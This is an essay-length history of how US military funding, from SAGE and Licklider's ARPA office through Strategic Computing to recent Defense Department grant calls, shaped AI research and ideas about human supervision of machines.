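Even allowing generously for these differences, the leading companies do not depend on military research money as the university laboratories of the 1960s did. The maximum value of Google's contract is about 0.1% of the capital spending its parent company, Alphabet, plans for 2026. But a small customer can still matter if a company expects larger orders later, as the prospect of defense orders mattered to IBM when it built the 701.

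The military's share of university AI funding could rise again without any increase in defense spending. The Trump administration's proposed budget for 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation by more than half, to $3.9 billion, according to ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026). If Congress agreed, AI professors would have less civilian money to apply for.

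### What the accounts leave out

Historians can sometimes find the total spent on classified research but not its subject. When Foster disputed Mansfield's figures in 1969, he said the total for academic research included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified. This gap is a particular problem for the history of AI oversight, because a classified study of how operators supervise automated weapons would be among the most relevant evidence.

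Research with several sponsors is also hard to classify as military or civilian. DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds, got its first grant from NASA, which was planning to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. DARPA supported it later. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose work in the 1980s helped revive neural networks, received funding from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, according to Pyati. Putting such research in a single category would either exaggerate or hide the military's role. Dividing it by dollars could also mislead, because the sponsor who paid for the first year may have mattered more than the one who paid for the next five.

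Most of the early figures here depend on the National Research Council's account of AI, which relied mainly on published work, reports by the research centers and interviews with their leaders. It made little use of the funding agencies' own records. Laboratory leaders can describe well what the money allowed them to do, but they may not have known why an agency gave it to them, and they have reason to remember their work as independent.

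Even complete accounts would not show what researchers assumed. ARPA justified Project MAC to the military as a command-and-control program. Licklider, who chose MIT for it, wanted to change how people thought about computing and to make computers a means of communication. McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their institutions' AI research in those years as essentially free of immediate applications. The $2.3 million a year is compatible with all of these views and does not show which of them, if any, affected the programs people wrote.

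## Air defense, ARPA's computing office and the Strategic Computing program

Unlike budgets, archives and interviews can show what officials asked for and what researchers did with the money. Historians have used them to study air defense in the 1950s, the early years of ARPA's computing office, and Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that ran from 1983 to 1993.

### What SAGE left to people

The Air Force wanted to automate air defense because its crews relayed radar reports by telephone and teletype, which was slow and imprecise. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which officially began in 1954, put a digital computer in each direction center to combine the reports into one picture and coordinate the defenses, according to Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003). Its designers meant it to defend against bombers, but intercontinental missiles had made it out of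 date by the time it went into operation in 1958.

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran ARPA's computing office, worked on displays for air defense at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said the planners had needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists". His group wanted the screen to show an aircraft's track instead of separate blips, with color marking the most recent part, so that operators could see which way it was going. Engineers at the laboratory also built a light gun for pointing at the screen and later turned it into a light pen.

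In SAGE, commanders and weapons directors made decisions with the computer's help, while many other operators kept the process going. In a 1958 report to the Air Force, Licklider complained that the designers had first meant SAGE to be largely automatic. He thought they had added most of the operators to do tasks that proved impractical for the computer. He described the result as "men aiding the machine".

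Much of the human role in SAGE therefore existed because automation was incomplete, rather than because of a principle that people should keep authority over machines. An operator who was there because the program couldn't interpret a faint radar signal didn't need the power to overrule the program, and a better program would have removed the job. There was a stronger case for keeping commanders, because they decided what to do about an approaching aircraft.

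IBM used its experience with SAGE to build Sabre, American Airlines' reservation network. Kita argues that Sabre went further toward full automation, because its program decided which seats to reserve or cancel, a role equivalent to the SAGE commander's. A wrong booking is much easier to correct than a wrong interception, which suggests that the seriousness of mistakes helped keep people in charge of SAGE's decisions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sabre grew out of SAGE.

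### Newell at the simulated air-defense center

RAND began studying the human side of air defense at about the same time. In August 1950 its consultant John Kennedy called for research on how people behave as parts of a man-machine system. RAND set up its Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951, and by October the staff included three psychologists and Allen Newell, a mathematician who later worked on the Logic Theorist.

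The laboratory's first study recreated the air-defense direction center at Tacoma, Washington, along with parts of three early-warning stations. From 1952 to 1954, psychologists and computer programmers simulated enemy attacks and watched how the crew behaved, according to *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the experiments. The psychologists had to keep intervening to make the simulation work, so they struggled to remain detached from what they were observing. They treated the crew as a component of the system whose performance they could test under pressure.

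Newell and Simon's view of thinking may have come from this setting. They came to see thinking as information processing, in which a mind, like a computer program, takes in symbols, changes them according to rules and uses the result to choose what to do next. Work in an air-defense center fits that description fairly well. One person might read a report and mark a position on a map, and another might compare the mark with known flights and decide whether to pass on a warning.

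The dates are consistent with air defense having influenced Newell's work on AI. He had spent several years around the laboratory when he presented a paper on a chess-playing machine at a computer conference in March 1955, shortly before he, Simon and J.C. Shaw built the Logic Theorist. There is also some evidence that he had contact with other people in air defense, since his paper was in the same session as three papers on pattern recognition by researchers from Lincoln Laboratory, judging by the page numbers in the proceedings. Klahr and Waterman (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begin their history of AI at RAND with Newell, Shaw and Simon, but a shared employer does not show that air defense gave them the idea.

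The order of events counts against a military origin. Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Laboratories, published a paper on programming a computer to play chess in March 1950, more than a year before RAND's laboratory opened. The popular book *Giant Brains, or Machines that Think* had appeared in 1949. Anyone who read about computers could therefore have come across the general idea that a machine might think by following rules.

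Comparison with civilian work is less helpful. By 1959 IBM had a program that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. But the program came after the Logic Theorist and may have followed its example.

RAND probably gave Newell a vivid example of information processing, access to programmers and a collaborator in Simon, but not the basic idea. Even if air defense shaped Newell and Simon's picture of thinking, it did not give their program, the Logic Theorist, a method of human supervision. Unlike the arrangement of people that RAND was studying, the program had no crew, no commander and nobody watching a display as it searched for proofs.

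### The division of labor in "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

The evidence for a military origin is much better in Licklider's case. In 1957 he wrote a manuscript called "The Truly SAGE System", which Kita found in Licklider's papers. It described a network of information centers, each with a large computer that several people could use at once. The users would be scientists and engineers instead of radar crews. Licklider used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" in his 1958 report to the Air Force on the roles of people in its future systems. The Air Force also provided most of the support for his well-known paper of the same name.

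In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) gave people the job of setting goals, forming hypotheses, choosing criteria and judging the computer's output. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the results. In a secondary role, it could also evaluate possible courses of action when it had enough data for a statistical analysis. People would take over when something very unlikely happened. Licklider warned that such events, taken together, are often too probable to neglect.

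Licklider also hoped that computers would accept goals and work out some of the steps themselves. Programmers had to specify each step, whereas people usually give one another goals, such as getting from Boston to Los Angeles, without listing every turn. His idea is close to what engineers call supervisory control, but with more conversation between the person and the machine.

Licklider based part of his argument on a 1957 record of how he spent his own working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate and hoped he wasn't typical.

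Licklider thought war made it urgent for people to work directly with computers. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and waits until next week for the computer to run the program. By the time the commander gets the result, a 20-foot sheet of numbers, the battle is long over. Licklider thought a corporation president would want to work directly with a computer only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. A military commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

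This division of labor was based on what people and computers were good at in 1960. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider concluded that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

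A designer who adopts Licklider's rule that people set goals and judge results is therefore relying on a forecast about the abilities of people and computers. The case for the rule weakens as computers get better at judging. It would not weaken in the same way if it rested on responsibility, because a commander would have to answer for an attack however good the computer was. Licklider did not make that argument in the paper.

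### A command-and-control budget for interactive computing

In June 1961 the Pentagon's research directorate made ARPA responsible for improving command and control. A study for ARPA that November set automation as the ultimate goal, but found that people commonly overrated what computers could do. It concluded that, for the time being, a commander's staff "must still be the dominant information processing elements". The study recommended research on programming, languages for communicating with machines, reliability, and processes such as pattern recognition and decision making. It did not mention time-sharing, which became Licklider's priority.

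ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, wanted someone to run this research along with a program in behavioral science. Licklider and a colleague, Fred Frick, went to see him. Neither wanted to leave his job, but a Pentagon official, Eugene Fubini, persuaded them that one should, so they tossed a coin. Licklider had told Fubini that command and control was essentially a problem of how people and computers interact, and that it was ridiculous to base it on batch processing, in which users hand in their programs and wait for the computer to run them in turn. Fubini and Ruina agreed.

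When Licklider started in October 1962, his office had a single contract, with the System Development Corporation, a company that had grown out of RAND's air-defense work. The company was using a computer left over from SAGE for batch processing. Licklider got it to turn the machine into a time-sharing system and contracted with a small outside firm to help. He later told Aspray and Norberg that he knew he was "cheating a little bit" by insisting on his own vision. Officials at first thought he was running a command-and-control office, and whenever he could, he got them to say "interactive computing" instead.

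Of the first nine organizations that Licklider's office funded, eight did work related to time-sharing. Kita finds this strange because the time-sharing systems of the day could not support the graphic displays that command and control needed. Douglas Engelbart, who was designing new ways for people to work with computers at the Stanford Research Institute, asked for a local machine with an interactive workstation. Licklider instead had him connect a display to the System Development Corporation's computer in Santa Monica, and Engelbart recalled the first year as very unproductive. Kita attributes the focus on time-sharing to a personal plan that Licklider pursued alongside the official one. Licklider wanted a network of "thinking centers" where people shared information, and he needed time-sharing to build it.

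Licklider also turned down at least one request from inside the Pentagon. An official responsible for some kind of inventory wanted to query his 24 databases from a terminal in his office. Licklider found that most of them used batch processing and that converting the records would cost millions of dollars. He told the official that the research might make this possible in ten years.

In another interview from 1988, published by the Computer History Museum (2016), Licklider said that he had gone to Washington to promote interactive computing. All this makes command and control look like a label he found convenient, but he knew a good deal about military problems and took them seriously. In the 1950s he had led an Air Force committee on whether a fighter-interceptor needed a crew of one or two. While at ARPA he visited military sites to keep up with possible applications.

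Licklider also did not mislead his superiors about his plans. He recalled 26 years later that Ruina thought interactive computing might make a real difference to command and control, and that the program was small enough to be worth the risk. Licklider had a reason to present his dealings with Ruina favorably, however. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* credits him with describing his vision in a way that appealed to both the military and researchers. This persuasion worked partly because the military case was plausible.

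Licklider's closeness to the researchers makes it even harder to tell what the sponsor wanted. He worked on the proposal for Project MAC with Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he then apparently reviewed it without outside advice before sending it to Ruina. He later directed the project. In other cases, he told Aspray and Norberg, he "practically wrote the proposal" because he could not convince the researcher that it had to have milestones. A proposal under a researcher's name might therefore be in the sponsor's words.

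His successor, Ivan Sutherland, predicted that interest in people working with computers would give way, in the distant future, to computers that sensed and acted on the world directly. If a computer could prove theorems by itself, he argued, a system for helping mathematicians prove them would be useless. Yet he shifted the office's money toward computer graphics, which was closer to the original military request than time-sharing had been. The two directors had the same military charge but held nearly opposite views about whether people would stay in the system, so the charge alone cannot explain either view.

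### Heilmeier's six questions

In the 1960s ARPA's computing office did little to control how its main centers spent their money, and Newell later recalled that his group told the office only "in sort of general terms" what they would do. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, changed this by asking six questions about every proposal. Three were about the idea: what current practice could not do, how far the technology had come and what the researchers would add. The other three were about checking results: how to measure success, which milestones and "mid-term exams" the project would face, and how he could tell that it was making progress.

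Heilmeier recalled that a delegation of AI researchers told him his job was to give the money to good people without asking questions. He thought this was irresponsible and that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He regarded DARPA as an agency with a military mission and mocked its existing style by calling it "NSF West", after the National Science Foundation.

Heilmeier cut speech research sharply when it missed its benchmarks. He promoted a simulated Navy command center that was networked to other centers and could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. Licklider had returned to run the computing office in 1974, but Roland and Shiman say Heilmeier drove him out. They estimate that basic research's share of the office's money fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to about 40% in the second half of the decade. The National Research Council dates the change earlier,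 but either way Heilmeier sped up a shift that others had begun.

Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, judges Heilmeier more favorably, saying that he worked effectively with leading AI researchers and mediated between them and the Pentagon. Both accounts could be right, since a mediator who wants to protect a budget may have to demand results that researchers dislike.

The reforms changed how the sponsor controlled researchers much more than how people controlled machines. None of the six questions is about what a person should decide or whether an operator can stop the system. Researchers could have answered the question about success by measuring those things, but a speech program could also meet an accuracy target while giving a commander no way to tell when it had misrecognized a word. Heilmeier's lasting influence on AI, if he had any, seems more likely to be the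 habit of judging research by milestones and benchmarks than any idea about human authority.

### Three applications for Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who became director of the computing office in 1979, wanted to rebuild its support for basic research. He believed that better chips, faster computers and advances in AI would lead to useful applications, but that nobody could predict exactly which ones. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, thought that Congress would not pay for general improvements in technology. Their compromise became Strategic Computing. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years, and *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) puts the eventual cost higher.

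A plan from May 1983 presented military applications as a possible result of the research. Cooper thought this would not win over Congress, which had made funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. The version published in October presented the applications as the reason for developing the technology. Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped define three of these applications. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, which might scout across a minefield with nobody on board. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a computer assistant for the cockpit. The Navy would get a battle management system to help a fleet commander plan against several targets.

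Kahn had the research in mind before anyone chose the applications, which supports the view that command and control was a label. But the applications also changed the research goals by adding requirements that could be tested. The plan called for programs that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a noisy place, because the applications would need them.

Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985 and narrowed Strategic Computing's aims, described several ways for the program to divide work between people and machines. When time was short, a machine might take primary responsibility, as in the land vehicle, or advise and assist a person, as in the Pilot's Associate. Battle management systems would support officers as they planned and gave orders.

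### The pilot's authority and what DARPA got

The Pilot's Associate left the pilot in command and gave the computer the role of a "virtual crew member". Licklider's committee had studied in the 1950s whether one person could run such a complicated aircraft, and this was one possible answer. The pilot would speak commands, keeping both hands free to fly. Early studies divided the software into five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They covered mission planning, the condition of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot, according to the Good Science Project.

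In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The program identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Its authority seems to have varied with the task, since it advised the pilot on maneuvers but carried out some smaller actions itself.

If the program released flares without waiting for approval, the pilot was on the loop for flares and in the loop for evasive maneuvers. That division would have been sensible, because a wasted flare usually does much less harm than a bad turn. It would also be hard to describe with one autonomy level for the whole system.

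The pilot's authority also depended on the computer's speed. The computer took 180 minutes to do the calculations for 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, advice the pilot needed within ten seconds would take a minute to arrive. The pilot would still be formally in command, but would have to decide without the advice. The delay did not put the project behind schedule, because Lockheed had not yet used the fastest available machines and DARPA expected better ones.

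The Air Force treated the Pilot's Associate as more than a way to justify a research budget, and its laboratory at Wright-Patterson did most of the direct planning. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft. The companies agreed to cover half the cost of development because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

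A second successful demonstration in November 1989 included reasoning from imperfect sensor data, and the project then moved toward a version for real aircraft. The Air Force had hoped to fly it on missions within three years. By about 1991 it was becoming clear that the contractors would not finish it, though some of what they learned about combining expert systems went into later projects.

The rest of the program also fell short of its largest goals. Computer vision, which the land vehicle needed, improved for particular uses but could not match people's speed or accuracy, and a vision system for navigation did not carry over to manufacturing. Work on language went better. By 1986 the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman had a system with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words that seemed ready for testing in naval battle management, and by 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a speech system that recognized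 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. Salisbury reports that both kinds of work led to military and commercial applications. The program's original AI goals had disappeared by 1990.

DARPA also influenced the evidence about Strategic Computing. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, and its agents wanted the right to approve the manuscript. The historians resisted, and the contract ended before they had finished. They saw more records than an outsider would have, but never got the full access DARPA had promised. They did not think anyone was hiding anything, and they found that documents from former employees' garages and attics largely agreed with the interviews. The Good Science Project relies on their book for parts of its account, so the two sources are not independent.

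### A design goal or a label

Licklider suggested a good way to tell a military design goal from a military label. He told Aspray and Norberg that soldiers, scientists and businesspeople all need the same things from computers when those needs are described broadly, but that their needs differ in the details. A scientist studying speech may want a program that follows continuous conversation, while an intelligence officer may want one that picks out a few important words, such as "Secretary of Defense". A project that deals with such details is serving a particular user.

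By this standard, command and control was a real design goal in SAGE, whose engineers had to decide how to show a bomber's path on a screen. It was also one in the Pilot's Associate, which needed a computer small enough for a cockpit and speech recognition that worked despite the noise. Some of the computing office's networking projects qualify too. Roland and Shiman write that the office developed the ARPANET without direct military support or demand. In the 1970s, however, it worked on radio links because ships, aircraft and moving headquarters could not use wired connections. Kahn, who worked on those links, had no difficulty justifying his projects to Heilmeier.

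Licklider's first years at ARPA mostly fail the test. He said he felt little pressure to make a military case for anything, and that he would have had to be more specific if he had stayed longer. "Label" is a reasonable word for how he used the command-and-control budget, as long as it does not imply that he was insincere.

The work with the loosest military requirements seems to have spread furthest. Time-sharing became a commercial service in the 1960s, while the Air Force never got a finished Pilot's Associate, so civilian AI is unlikely to have inherited much from the detailed requirements for cockpit systems. But projects with loose requirements could still reflect military thinking. Licklider had worked out his division of labor between people and computers while studying air defense and advising the Air Force, and he brought it with him to ARPA.

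## What grant calls and researchers' own accounts show

A grant call is a notice describing the research an agency hopes to fund. In recent calls from the US Defense Department, officials often link what they label basic research to the battlefield, but they also adopt techniques that academics had already made popular. Researchers who took military money in earlier decades mostly remember choosing their own problems. The main exception is testing, where some believe DARPA changed how their field measures success.

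### Seven thousand grant documents

Widder and colleagues began with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, the US government's grants website, of which the Defense Department had issued 9,292. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents dated from late 2007 to late 2023. The Word files they dropped were mostly instructions, templates or repeats, so excluding them probably lost little information.

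Widder and colleagues used three computer methods to choose which grant calls to read. They searched for calls by keyword, date or agency. They also clustered calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year, which revealed programs the department runs repeatedly. Finally, they used topic modeling to sort passages into 40 themes based on which words tend to appear together. Their findings come from reading the selected calls and are meant as leads for further research, not as a survey.

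Grant calls for "basic" research often state a military purpose. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". It also mentions training students "for the defense workforce". Other calls name specific military uses. In one for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army suggested that research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help aim artillery.

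Widder and colleagues describe the effect of such grant calls as "enlistment", a word they chose for its echo of military recruiting. Researchers have to describe a problem in the department's terms to win a grant, and they may start to think about it that way. Because the work is labelled "basic" research, they can regard it as unconnected to war. The enlistment is mutual, because officials also take up the methods and promises that researchers offer.

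It is plausible that military funding changes how researchers think, but grant calls can't confirm it. A professor might add a paragraph about artillery to please the reviewers without giving the subject any further thought. In 1970, some program managers similarly rewrote project descriptions to satisfy the Mansfield Amendment. Evidence of a change in thinking would have to come from what researchers did after they got the grant.

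### "One small problem"

Officials often praised a method in a call and then named a weakness that more research could fix. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat. In 2011, for example, officials complained that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of "average people with emotions". In a 2021 call, officials credited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but questioned its use for "problems of practical interest".

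The caveat justifies what the department has already spent and directs the next project toward military conditions. But almost any request for research money describes a method as promising but unfinished, whoever is paying, because nobody funds work on a method that has no promise or no problems left. The military influence would be in the officials' choice of which problem to name.

Calls can also carry vocabulary from one field to another. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm in computer science. The Defense Department passed the term on to people who study politics and culture. The department's interests changed too. In 2016 it sought links between brains and machines through the Vannevar Bush program, partly to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the purpose was to connect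 troops with AI systems.

### What DARPA wanted from people and machines

A search for "AI" among DARPA's documents returned 101 results, dated from March 2010 to June 2023. From these, Widder and colleagues chose calls that mentioned AI or machine learning and also described an expected use in battle. They found three themes: situational awareness, human-machine teaming, and spreading weapons and decisions across many linked systems.

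In 2010 DARPA wanted a smart camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognize events such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. It would send alerts by text message and show the video clips behind its conclusions, so a person could check those conclusions. By 2022 DARPA wanted people more closely involved. Analysts would work through images and video alongside a machine that learned new concepts from the same material.

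"Human-machine teaming" means treating the machine as a partner, and the machine may also watch the person. For example, a 2020 grant call was for ways to estimate the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera, although it would not show the wearer's face.

In a 2022 call that dealt more directly with supervision, officials listed faster missions and "reduced cognitive demands" on the troops who operate and supervise autonomous systems as benefits of the research. They treated supervision as a burden to reduce, but a person who has less to do may also notice less. The goal isn't unique to the military. Claude Code's automated check also spares users from approving each command.

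Widder and colleagues argue that talk of teaming reassures people that humans will control weapons, while making it easier to automate more of them. The wording of the calls supports this reading, but it doesn't show how much authority operators had in any system DARPA's contractors later built.

### Officials who followed the academics

The calls also provide good evidence that researchers influenced the military. A 2017 call asked for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to analyze networks. A 2024 call was entirely about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train by competing. Widder and colleagues say that such techniques appeared in calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. The second technique took longer than "shortly" suggests, since researchers introduced it ten years before the call, but the delay makes it even clearer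 that the research came first.

Other officials were dismissing deep learning at the same time. In calls from 2017 and 2018, they complained of its "crippling fragility" and doubted that a method needing so much data could control military systems. Several calls barred it altogether. Their caution was sensible, because a weapon that fails when conditions change slightly is much worse than a photo app that does. But academics and companies went ahead with deep learning, and these programs followed them on the most important choice of method in those years. From about 2020, the officials wrote about AI as inevitable.

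The study has other limits as an account of military influence. It can't show what agencies paid for, because calls record only what they hoped for. Awards would show the spending, and Widder and colleagues suggest studying contracts next. Their DARPA examples can't show how common battlefield references are, because they selected calls that contained such references. The documents also begin in 2007, too late to show where older ideas about supervising machines came from.

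The most serious gap is the lack of a civilian comparison. The original download included 36,883 calls from other agencies, so a comparison should be possible. A health agency may well ask researchers to explain how basic biology could help patients. If so, sponsors in general demand relevance, and military sponsors differ in what they count as relevant.

### How language researchers remember benchmarks

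Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers who work on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Widder and Gururaja worked on both this study and the one on grant calls, so the two are not fully independent. Senior researchers recalled a small community funded by DARPA with no required deliverables, an arrangement one of them called "patient money". Members of the community showed one another demonstrations and judged them largely by how surprising they were.

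Benchmarks, which are shared tests with numerical scores, spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One interviewee credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with making them a condition of funding. The interviewee summarized his attitude as "show me the metrics".

The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some regretted that ideas lost funding if they did not score well immediately, and neural networks were out of favor until about 2011. Others thought that comparing scores had helped people exchange ideas and give up methods they liked mainly for their elegance.

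This is the best testimony that a military sponsor influenced AI by deciding what counts as success, but the date is uncertain. Other interviewees named two DARPA program managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a tribute to Wayne dates the agency's change of priorities to the mid-1980s. But Heilmeier was already asking for "mid-term exams" in 1975. DARPA may have lost patience several times, or each generation of researchers may remember the rules it started under as the normal ones.

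Gururaja and colleagues number their interviewees, which shows that the phrase "patient money" and the story about Tether came from the same person. The evidence for DARPA's part in the change therefore depends heavily on one interviewee's memory. *A Blow to Computer Science Research* (Harsha, 2005), written while Tether was DARPA's director, gives that account some support. It relayed a New York Times report that DARPA was sharply cutting open-ended research at universities. But the report's sources were researchers, who had an interest in protecting the money, and DARPA could have cut open-ended research without demanding benchmarks.

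Some interviewees explained the use of benchmarks by the field's growth and didn't mention DARPA. When everyone in the field knew everyone else, reputation was enough to sort good work from bad. But the number of people publishing at the main venues grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and strangers needed another way to compare results. A field of that size would probably have adopted benchmarks under a civilian sponsor too, though DARPA may have made them spread sooner and given them more weight.

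### Money without direction

In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL project at Stanford, said that the technical content of his ARPA proposals was "all ours". ARPA officials might adjust a proposal to help it through the agency's front office. Licklider once told him to double his budget request. Feigenbaum said he could switch to machine learning halfway through a year if he decided it had become the most interesting problem, even if he had never mentioned it in his proposal.

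This need not contradict Licklider's memory of practically writing some proposals himself, since Feigenbaum may not have needed that help.

Feigenbaum's civilian sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, gave him less freedom than ARPA did. He said that the NIH had given him more money than ARPA over the years, but that each renewal took half a year of effort because other scientists had to approve it. To renew ARPA money, he mostly had to keep the officials informed. His account counts against the view that military funding came with more control than civilian funding.

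Researchers had this freedom only if ARPA chose to fund them. Licklider had come to Berkeley to recruit Feigenbaum, then a little-known assistant professor, probably because Newell and Simon had recommended him. Feigenbaum thought ARPA cared about excellence, but acknowledged that outsiders saw an "in" group of people who had studied under Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano. A typical National Science Foundation grant was $25,000 or $35,000, far too little for a large experimental system, while his ARPA budget grew from about $200,000 to $800,000. ARPA could therefore influence the field without directing anyone's research, by deciding whose ideas would get a proper trial.

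Newell had even more freedom at RAND. He told Norberg (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, that on his first day the head of the mathematics division said, "I have just bought all your time for the year," then gave it back and told him to do something interesting. He became interested in the air-defense laboratory, where he and Shaw worked out how to produce simulated radar pictures.

That job taught Newell to think of computers as machines for handling symbols instead of doing arithmetic. In November 1954 he heard Oliver Selfridge describe a program that recognized patterns, and called the effect on him "a conversion experience". The following weekend, he designed a system for understanding how people in an air-defense center behave, so air defense was more important to his AI work than the published record suggests. It was the problem at hand, though nobody had ordered him to study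 it.

A researcher may not notice this kind of influence, and officials could use it deliberately. David Tennenhouse, who directed a DARPA office in the 1990s, told Computing Research News that he could have "some indirect influence" on what individual researchers tried to do. He joined because, as a researcher, he wanted to stop computer science from settling into what he called a classical field.

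### An outlook that sponsors and researchers shared

Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988, also had a good deal of freedom, but drew a different conclusion from it. A fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, whose purpose was to support military research, paid for his first five years of graduate school. Fellows had to attend lunchtime speeches by the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, but the foundation knowingly funded opponents of militarism. Agre used some of his funded time to read philosophy and literary theory, and became a critic of AI.

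He thought the sponsors could leave researchers alone because the two groups already saw the world in similar ways. "Planning", for example, was an open scientific problem to a graduate student and a useful military capability to an official. Each could truthfully describe the same project in their own terms, so they had little to argue about.

This theory explains why so many researchers remember no interference, but it is hard to test. If orders from a sponsor are evidence of influence, and their absence is evidence of a shared outlook, nothing in a funding file could count against it. One way to test it might be to compare whether military-funded and civilian-funded laboratories treated planning differently.

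In 1987 Agre and David Chapman described a program that played a video game by responding to events as they happened, without first working out a complete plan. Agre believed that many researchers cited the paper partly because the military was growing more interested in autonomous battlefield robots, which would also have to cope with surprises. He wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced him as well, and decided he could not know.

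### The protest against Strategic Computing

Some computer scientists refused to take part. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers started in 1981 at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes the laboratory as a known refuge for people who wanted to work on computing without pressure to apply for DARPA money. One of CPSR's founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE.

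CPSR opposed both DARPA's Strategic Computing program and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for automatic defenses against Soviet missiles. In 1984 Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman warned that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations" and argued against letting them make decisions when a mistake could be devastating. Military plans prompted this argument about controlling AI, so military funding could have shaped ideas about oversight by provoking opposition, an effect that a list of grant recipients would not show.

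Suchman asked her colleagues whether they should call military computing wrong or only unworkable. Smith, the group's first president, preferred technical arguments, which suited an organization of experts. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky recounts making a similar case to the public in The Atlantic in 1985, when he explained why software would be a serious problem for missile defense. The weakness of technical arguments is that better software would answer them, while a moral objection to the weapons would remain.

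The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the missile defense program's advisory panel in 1985 because he thought the program's goals were unattainable. He wrote that he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the first meetings. His complaint is more convincing because he did not share all of the objections to military work held by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR).

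Supporters of Strategic Computing, including some at the Xerox laboratory, hoped it would change computer science research for generations, and CPSR feared that it would. Both sides expected the money to shape the field, although neither could yet know whether it would.

Terry Winograd, like Agre, is a counterexample to the idea that researchers simply absorb their sponsor's outlook. At MIT he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he described his part in obtaining money from ARPA's computing office. He later helped found CPSR, according to Stanford University's *Terry Winograd*, and was its president by 1989.

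In 1990, when CPSR was nearly out of money, the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave it $275,000 for work on online civil liberties. CPSR's next newsletter had almost nothing about its usual subjects. Finn and DuPont point out that members had been writing about civil liberties since the mid-1980s and that the end of the Cold War had already made nuclear weapons seem less urgent. These other causes make the effect of the civilian donation as hard to isolate as DARPA's effect on AI.

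### What memory and interest do to the accounts

Feigenbaum warned his interviewer that details fade after 20 years. He dated Heilmeier's time as head of DARPA to 1973–75 instead of 1975–77. The mistake does little harm to his general description of working for ARPA, but it would matter a lot to a historian trying to show that a demand for results came before a change in research.

Repetition can also distort researchers' accounts. Newell said his story of how AI began had become "a standard mythology". He also said he had only "an internalist's picture" of the later steps, in which each seemed to follow from the technical step before it. Someone who remembers events this way can be honest and still leave out why the researchers had a computer to use.

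Funded researchers have reason to remember their work as independent, and their critics have reason to dispute that. In the 1980s, an article from the Context Institute estimated that the Defense Department funded about two-thirds of all American computer science research. That estimate is too high if it includes research by companies, because all federal funding together covered a third or less of the total. *Military direction of academic CS research*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, concluded from the military's share of university funding that military agencies "directed" most of the research, but the share alone does not show this. An ACM committee was more careful and raised only a possible negative effect, according to *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* in The Scientist.

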